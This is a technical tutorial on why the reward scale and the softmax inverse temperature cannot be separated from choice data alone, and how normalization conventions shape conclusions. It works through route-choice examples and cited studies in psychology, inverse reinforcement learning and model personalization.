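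4. **Calculate a profile likelihood.** *Identifiability, Sensitivity, and Genetic Algorithms in Bacterial Biofilm Selection Models* (2025) describes the procedure, which is to fix one parameter at a time and re-estimate the others. Repeating this over a grid of values gives a curve. Values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% interval. In a typical dataset, the driver's weight on time has an interval from about −1.7 to 2.7. Keeping the weight on distance fixed at its true value of 0.5 instead of refitting it would give 0.06 to 0.94, which is far too narrow. *Parameter Identifiability of RNA Dynamics in PDE Transport Models of Fluorescence Recovery* (2025) found sharp peaks for parameters that its data could determine and flat curves for those it couldn't. It also fixed two parameters together to check whether the data could determine both.

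5. **Calculate the eigenvalues of the information matrix.** For the driver they are 39.3 in the direction where both weights rise together and 0.39 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. The data are therefore 100 times as informative about the first direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, as for c and β, and stays zero at other parameter values, the problem is probably structural. Eigenvalues depend on the units, so positive parameters should be in logarithms. They can also miss a distant second solution.

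6. **Refit under a second normalization.** Suppose that with β fixed at 1, one driver has weights of 0.6 on time and 0.9 on distance, and another has 1.2 and 1.8. If the weights have to sum to 1 instead, both drivers have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but β is 1.5 for one and 3 for the other. The likelihood and all choice probabilities should be identical under the two normalizations. If they aren't, the optimizer has failed or one of the constraints has changed the model. Any conclusion that changes, such as whether the drivers differ in their preferences or in their consistency, depends on the normalization and not on their choices.

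## What justifies fixing the scale

Suppose a researcher fixes β at 1 and fits the route choices of two drivers, Anna and Ben. The model has two weights, one per 10 minutes saved and one per dollar saved. Anna's fitted weights are 2 and 1, and Ben's are 4 and 2. A toll road that saves 10 minutes and costs a dollar is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to Anna and 4 − 2 = 2 to Ben, so Anna takes it 73% of the time and Ben takes it 88% of the time.

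Ben may care twice as much as Anna about both time and money, with both of them choosing equally consistently. Or they may care equally, with Ben choosing twice as consistently. Choices depend only on the product of reward scale and β, so no record of their routes can favour either explanation. The researcher has to fix the scale by some convention, and the common ones describe the two drivers differently:

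| Normalization | Anna's weights and β | Ben's weights and β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | (2, 1), β = 1 | (4, 2), β = 1 |
| Weights sum to 1 | (0.67, 0.33), β = 3 | (0.67, 0.33), β = 6 |
| Weights have length 1 | (0.89, 0.45), β = 2.24 | (0.89, 0.45), β = 4.47 |
| Weight on a dollar is 1 | (2, 1), β = 1 | (2, 1), β = 2 |

All four rows give identical choice probabilities, so they fit any dataset equally well. As van Maanen and Miletić point out, a good fit therefore can't justify choosing the usual constraint over another.

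### What the common normalizations hold constant

Fixing β at 1 means measuring rewards in units of noise. Ben's weight of 4 means that saving 10 minutes raises his log-odds of taking a route by 4. This is a valid description of his behaviour, but it shows how much he cares about saving time relative to Anna only if they are equally consistent.

Making the weights sum to 1 moves the whole difference into β. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this constraint to personalize generative models. The method starts with models that are each trained to do well on one quality measure, such as the clarity of a story. A user chooses between pairs of outputs, and the method infers how much weight the user puts on each measure. It then averages the models' parameters using those weights.

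They prove that requiring the weights to sum to 1 separates them from the temperature, τ. Choices determine each weight divided by τ, which for Anna gives (2, 1). Since the weights sum to 1, these numbers sum to 1/τ, so τ = 1/3 and her weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The proof requires comparisons that vary enough to determine every weight divided by τ, so it wouldn't apply if every route saved equal amounts of time and money.

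This requirement is harder to meet when there are many weights. One of the tasks in the study has 29 quality measures, which leaves 28 free directions once the weights sum to 1. Ten comparisons can give direct information about at most ten of those directions. In simulations with 10 and 25 comparisons, the method's 90% intervals for the weights divided by τ contained the true values about 89% of the time. But intervals based on the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so the good coverage doesn't show that the choices added much information about these values.

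The sum-to-1 constraint is easy to defend for this application because the averaging needs weights that sum to 1 and doesn't use τ. Anna and Ben would therefore get the same personalized model whichever explanation of their choices is true. With 100 comparisons each, simulated users preferred the personalized model to an equally weighted one in 64 to 92% of decided cases, depending on the task. This result supports the estimated trade-offs but doesn't test the estimate of τ.

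Shen and colleagues also explain why they don't fix τ at 1 as well. They divide the differences in each comparison by the largest one, so the weighted difference always lies between −1 and 1. With τ = 1, every predicted probability would then lie between 27% and 73%, however clear the user's preferences were. Only one constraint is needed to fix the scale, and the other would restrict behaviour. (Dividing each comparison by its largest difference changes the model too, because it treats a slight improvement on every measure like a large one.)

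When people have different trade-offs, who seems more consistent can depend on how the weights are normalized. Suppose that with β = 1, Carl has weights of 3 on time and 0.5 on money, and Dana has weights of 2 and 2. If the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, Carl has β = 3.5 and Dana has β = 4, so Dana seems more consistent. If they are rescaled to have length 1, Carl has β = 3.04 and Dana has β = 2.83, so Carl seems more consistent.

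Even changing the unit of time can reverse the order. When time is measured in hours instead of 10-minute units, the weight on time is 18 for Carl and 12 for Dana. With weights that sum to 1, Carl's β becomes 18.5 and Dana's becomes 14. Shen and colleagues standardize every quality measure, which settles the units but makes them depend on the outputs used for standardizing. The comparison is clearer if it specifies the choices involved. Carl is more consistent when routes differ only in time, and Dana when they differ only in cost.

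Money is the natural unit in travel research. Anna and Ben both value 10 minutes at $2, or $12 an hour, in every row of the table. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* lists scale normalization, a correct set of available routes and a correct utility function among the conditions for interpreting marginal utilities, values of time and welfare effects. Of these quantities, the value of time depends least on the normalization because it is a ratio.

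A practical drawback of using money as the unit is that the researcher has to divide by the weight on money. If Anna's weight of 1 has a standard error of 0.5, its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98. With her weight on time held at 2, the value of 10 minutes could be anywhere from about $1 to $100. Also, if Ben has less money than Anna, a dollar may matter more to him, and using dollars as the unit would make him look more consistent.

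### A common scale for action values

*Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats β as a measure of ability. Xu and Ji developed the model to score people on interactive tasks, such as puzzles and educational games, using every move and not just the final result. The model estimates one value function for everybody. In each state, it calculates each action's advantage by subtracting the average value of the available actions from that action's value. It then divides all advantages by their root mean square over the moves people made. Each person has their own β, which multiplies these shared advantages.

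This gives every β the same units, but β measures ability only if we assume that everyone shares the same values. If Anna and Ben were players instead of drivers, the model would give Ben twice Anna's β because it doesn't allow him to care more about winning. The assumption is more plausible for a puzzle with a stated goal than for an open-ended game. Xu and Ji warn that an earlier model of this kind may confuse ability with differences in goals or in understanding of the task, and the same concern applies to their own model.

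In logs from a science game, people with a higher β collected more reward, completed more tasks and played more efficiently. These correlations show that β is relevant to success, but they don't distinguish skill from motivation, since a player who cares more about the game should also do better on all three measures.

The common scale also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a game has one state with three actions, worth 3, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average gives advantages of 2, −1 and −1. If nearly everyone picks the best action, the root mean square is close to 2. If people pick at random, it is 1.41. The same player would get a β about 41% higher in a sample of experts than in a sample of beginners. This doesn't affect comparisons within one sample, but comparing two studies would require the same scale factor in both.

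### What changes with the normalization

Fixing the scale does not change predictions that depend only on the product of reward scale and β. These include choice probabilities in the fitted setting and, if the person's noise stays the same, those for new routes that combine time and money differently. Fixing the scale also does not change the optimal policy or the ratios between weights. If the rewards have no fixed zero, only the ratios between differences stay the same.

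Conclusions about the absolute size of a reward, or about which of two people feels more strongly, depend on how the scale is fixed. Suppose a city wants to give its one free toll pass to the driver who would benefit more. With β fixed at 1, that driver is Ben, whose weights are twice as large as Anna's, but with a dollar as the unit, the two would benefit equally. Their route choices can't show which comparison is right.

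Whether the normalization affects predictions about a change in noise depends on the change. If a navigation aid doubled everyone's β, the log-odds of taking the toll road would rise from 1 to 2 for Anna and from 2 to 4 for Ben, so the probabilities would be 88% and 98% under every normalization. Suppose instead that the aid made everyone as consistent as the most consistent driver. Anna's probability would rise from 73% to 88% if she had been less consistent than Ben, but would stay at 73% if she had been equally consistent and cared less.

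Even when everything is in dollars, some welfare calculations depend on how the researcher interprets the noise, and choosing a different normalization doesn't change that. The economists' version of the softmax rule treats the noise as part of each option's value. Under this version, opening a second route with the same time and cost as an existing one is worth ln(2)/β on average, because drivers can take whichever suits them better that day. This comes to $0.69 for Anna and $0.35 for Ben. If the noise consists of mistakes, the new route is worth nothing to either of them.

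### The fixed parameter and correlations with outside measures

Psychologists often correlate fitted parameters with measures such as age, anxiety or brain activity. Van Maanen and Miletić show how the scale constraint affects these correlations, starting with signal detection theory, in which a person reports a faint signal whenever their internal evidence exceeds a criterion. The evidence averages 0 without a signal and d′ with one, and has a standard deviation of s in both cases. Multiplying d′, s and the criterion by the same positive number leaves every response probability unchanged.

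Van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 people with 200 trials each. An outside factor ranged from −1 to 1, and each person's criterion was within 0.1 of it. The other two parameters were unrelated to the factor, with d′ between 0.9 and 1.1 and s between 0.7 and 1.3. When they fixed s at 1, as is usual, the factor correlated strongly with the criterion, which matches how the data were simulated. When they fixed d′ at 1 instead, the factor correlated most strongly with s and less with the criterion. When they fixed the criterion at 1, the factor had a weak negative correlation with d′ and an even weaker one with s.

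The result with d′ fixed is surprising because rescaling alone shouldn't produce it. Fixing d′ at 1 divides the criterion by a number that varies by only 10% in either direction. In this design, the true ratio of criterion to d′ correlates with the factor at about 0.99, slightly higher than the 0.98 for the ratio of criterion to s, and s/d′ is unrelated to the factor. The reported pattern probably comes from estimation error in a small sample or from the separate search that van Maanen and Miletić used to find s. Fixing the criterion at 1 isn't a legitimate normalization here, because about half of the simulated people have a negative criterion, and multiplying a negative number by a positive one can't give 1.

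The general warning still holds, and it matters most when the fixed parameter varies with the outside factor. If anxious people had noisier evidence but the same d′, fixing s at 1 would make anxiety seem to lower d′. Similarly, if Anna is more anxious than Ben, fixing β at 1 associates anxiety with caring less about rewards, whereas constraining the weights to sum to 1 associates it with less consistent choice.

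Their reanalysis of real data gives a better example. It uses the linear ballistic accumulator, a model of choices and response times in which evidence for each response rises steadily until one response reaches a threshold. Van Maanen and Miletić correlated its parameters with how precisely people could reproduce a time interval:

| Constraint | Main finding |
| --- | --- |
| Variability of evidence for the correct response = 1 | Better timers have higher thresholds |
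| Variability of evidence for the wrong response = 1 | Similar trends, but they don't support the original conclusion |
| Average evidence rates sum to 1 | Better timers have higher thresholds |
| Threshold = 1 | Better timers accumulate evidence for the wrong response more slowly |

The first and last rows suggest different psychological explanations (greater caution and better suppression of irrelevant information), but both are consistent descriptions of the same behaviour. For example, suppose a good timer has a threshold of 4, a poor timer has a threshold of 2, and evidence for the wrong response rises at a rate of 1 for both. Setting both thresholds to 1 changes the rate to 0.25 for the good timer and 0.5 for the poor one. The good timer has the lower ratio of rate to threshold in either case, and the constraint determines whether the threshold or the rate seems to vary.

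Van Maanen and Miletić recommend stating the units of every parameter, just as a car's fuel consumption is given in litres per kilometre, not just litres. In their learning model, the units also affect the direction of an effect, because choices determine the product of β and the reward weight, not the ratio they print. If depressed people have a lower fitted β when the reward weight is fixed at 1, a lower reward weight could explain it. Under the printed ratio, the reward weight would have to be higher.

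They also suggest fixing only the group average of the scaling parameter and letting individuals vary around it. This avoids assuming that everyone has the same value, but the individual estimates then depend on an assumption about how much reward scale and β each vary between people, which Anna's and Ben's choices can't test. Ben's product of reward scale and β is twice Anna's. If the two parameters vary equally in the model, Ben's estimate for each will be about 1.41 times Anna's. If one varies more, its estimates will account for more of the difference.

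### Rewards shared across conditions or people

A researcher can learn about changes in β by assuming that the rewards stay the same. Suppose Anna takes the toll road 73% of the time when driving alone and 62% when talking on the phone. Her log-odds fall from 1 to 0.5. If the phone call doesn't change how much she cares about time and money, it halves her β. The researcher can fix β at 1 for driving alone and estimate a β of 0.5 for driving while on the phone.

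Fixing β at 1 in both conditions would be a mistake, because with the same weights the model would have to predict the same probability, about 68%, for both. Van Maanen and Miletić cite Donkin, Brown and Heathcote's warning against this kind of overconstraint. Unlike a normalization, an extra constraint can make the fit worse, so data can provide evidence against it.

In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) apply the idea of shared rewards to groups whose members aren't known in advance. Their model has several reward functions and several temperatures, and each recorded path comes from one reward function paired with one temperature. Two animals can therefore have the same destination but differ in how directly they travel to it. The researchers centre the rewards so that their weighted average over the actions in each state is zero, which removes potential shaping. They also scale every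 reward function to length 1, which removes the trade-off with temperature.

Under these constraints, they prove that the distribution of sufficiently long paths determines the rewards, the temperatures and the share of paths from each combination of reward and temperature. The proof assumes that the researcher knows the environment and the discount factor, and that every state is reachable from every other. For two rewards, two temperatures and 80 states, 639 steps per path are enough, though fewer may suffice. In simulations with true temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, the estimates approached these values as paths got longer. With only ten steps per path, adding more paths improved the estimated rewards but barely helped sort the paths into groups.

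If two groups of paths share a reward, the assumed length of the reward affects their absolute temperatures but not the ratio between them. In the simulation, the less consistent group has three times the temperature of the other, and this would still be true if every reward had length 10.

Setting every reward function to length 1 does more than fix the scale, because the model has only one free scale overall. Suppose one group of animals wants to go north and another wants to go south twice as strongly, and both groups include individuals with temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. Scaling both rewards to length 1 changes the southward group's temperatures to 0.25 and 0.75, so the model needs four temperatures instead of two. Fixing the length of one reward is enough to set the scale, and fixing both adds the assumption that the two groups care equally strongly. Without that assumption, the researcher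 can estimate the relative strength of the two rewards, but only by assuming that both groups have the same temperatures.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the constraint that every reward has length 1, a model with a common temperature can't reproduce one with several temperatures and the same number of components. If rewards can have any length, dividing each reward by the temperature it was paired with gives a common-temperature model that reproduces the original exactly. For instance, one reward at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5 is equivalent to two rewards at a temperature of 1, one three times as strong as the other.

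In the analysis of 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks, the preferred model had four rewards and three temperatures. A model with twelve rewards of different strengths and one common temperature would fit the same paths equally well. Under either description, the twelve rewards fall into four families whose members differ only in strength. This grouping is a finding about the storks, but attributing the differences in strength to temperature is an interpretation.

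Storks with higher temperatures moved in more variable directions and tended to be farther ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the birds in front explore for rising air and the others follow their cues. If so, the reward function omits the purpose of the leading birds' detours, and useful exploration appears in the model as noise.

Games offer another way to use shared rewards. Virk and colleagues' method assumes a length for the payoff weights. They prove that it works if and only if the observed play determines the direction of the weights and isn't uniformly random. Both players in their games have the same temperature. If the temperatures could differ, the players' opposed payoffs could identify the ratio between the two temperatures, just as Anna's unchanged weights identify the effect of the phone call. But this would require a win to matter equally to both players,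 because a player who cares twice as much would seem to have half the temperature.

In their extension to games with several steps, Virk and colleagues apply "length 1" to the weights for long-run action values, not immediate rewards. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step has a long-run value of 10. Fixing that value at 1, instead of the reward, would make the estimated temperature ten times smaller. Temperatures from the two versions of the method therefore have to be converted before they can be compared.

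### Response times

Response times can help to explain why someone has a high β. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence starts halfway between two boundaries and moves noisily towards one of them at an average rate v. The person responds when it reaches a boundary. If the boundaries are a distance B apart and the noise has standard deviation s, the log-odds of choosing the better option are vB/s², and the average decision time is

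(B / 2v) × tanh(vB / 2s²)

Suppose s = 1, and one driver has v = 2 and B = 1 while another has v = 1 and B = 2. Both have log-odds of 2 and take the better route 88% of the time, but the average decision takes the first driver 0.19 seconds and the second 0.76 seconds. Fitting choices alone would give both drivers the same β, while response times show that the first accumulates evidence faster and the second waits for more of it.

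This model needs its own scale constraint, because doubling v, B and s leaves both the log-odds and the decision times unchanged. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* fixes the variance of the noise at 1 for this reason. Response times don't separate reward scale from the person's ability to use rewards either. If the rate v is proportional to the difference in value, someone may have a high v because they care more about the reward or because they turn values into evidence more efficiently. These two factors multiply each other, as reward scale and β do in the softmax rule.

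Response times are more useful for parameters that choices determine in principle but only poorly in practice, such as learning rates. Ballard and McClure (2019) calculated in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability* that a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the learning rate needs about 136 people because of fitting error, 60% more than the 85 a standard power analysis suggests. Using response times as well as choices substantially improved the recovery of learning rates. In simulations, adding a prior improved it further, but with real data it interfered with the benefit of response times, perhaps because the prior was wrong.

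A clinical example suggests that this can change conclusions. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* reports a lower learning rate in patients with schizophrenia, which earlier choice-only models had missed even in the same dataset. The joint model also accurately predicted a later test phase that the researchers had left out of the fit, while the choice-only model overestimated performance. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a stable estimate or a better fit to the original choices.

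### Testing a claim under another normalization

The last step of the recovery protocol, a second normalization, can also test claims about real people. To be defensible, the second normalization has to apply to everyone in the sample and leave all choice probabilities unchanged. Making the weights sum to 1, for example, doesn't work for someone whose weights are 1 and −1. The check usually requires no new fit, because the researcher can simply rescale the existing estimates. For Anna and Ben, it gives:

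| Claim | Unchanged? | What would support it, or a claim that is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna and Ben both value 10 minutes at $2 | Yes | Already a ratio |
| Ben cares more about saving time than Anna | No | Evidence that they are equally consistent |
| Ben chooses more consistently than Anna | No | Evidence that they care equally about time or money |
| Saving 10 minutes raises Ben's log-odds twice as much as Anna's | Yes | Already in terms of the product of reward scale and β |
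| Talking on the phone makes Anna less consistent | No | Evidence that she cares just as much about time and money during a call |

A claim that fails may still be true, but it needs support from outside the fitted choices. Evidence about which parameter stays constant is more persuasive than convention. For example, suppose Anna and Ben had answered the same easy questions about which of two numbers was larger. Similar error rates would make it somewhat more plausible that they are also equally careful when choosing routes. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since people may be careful in one task and careless in another.

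A claim that holds under every normalization can still be wrong, because all normalizations share the model's other assumptions. For example, a model that leaves out lapses shrinks large value differences more than small ones, and rescaling the weights does not change the distorted ratios.
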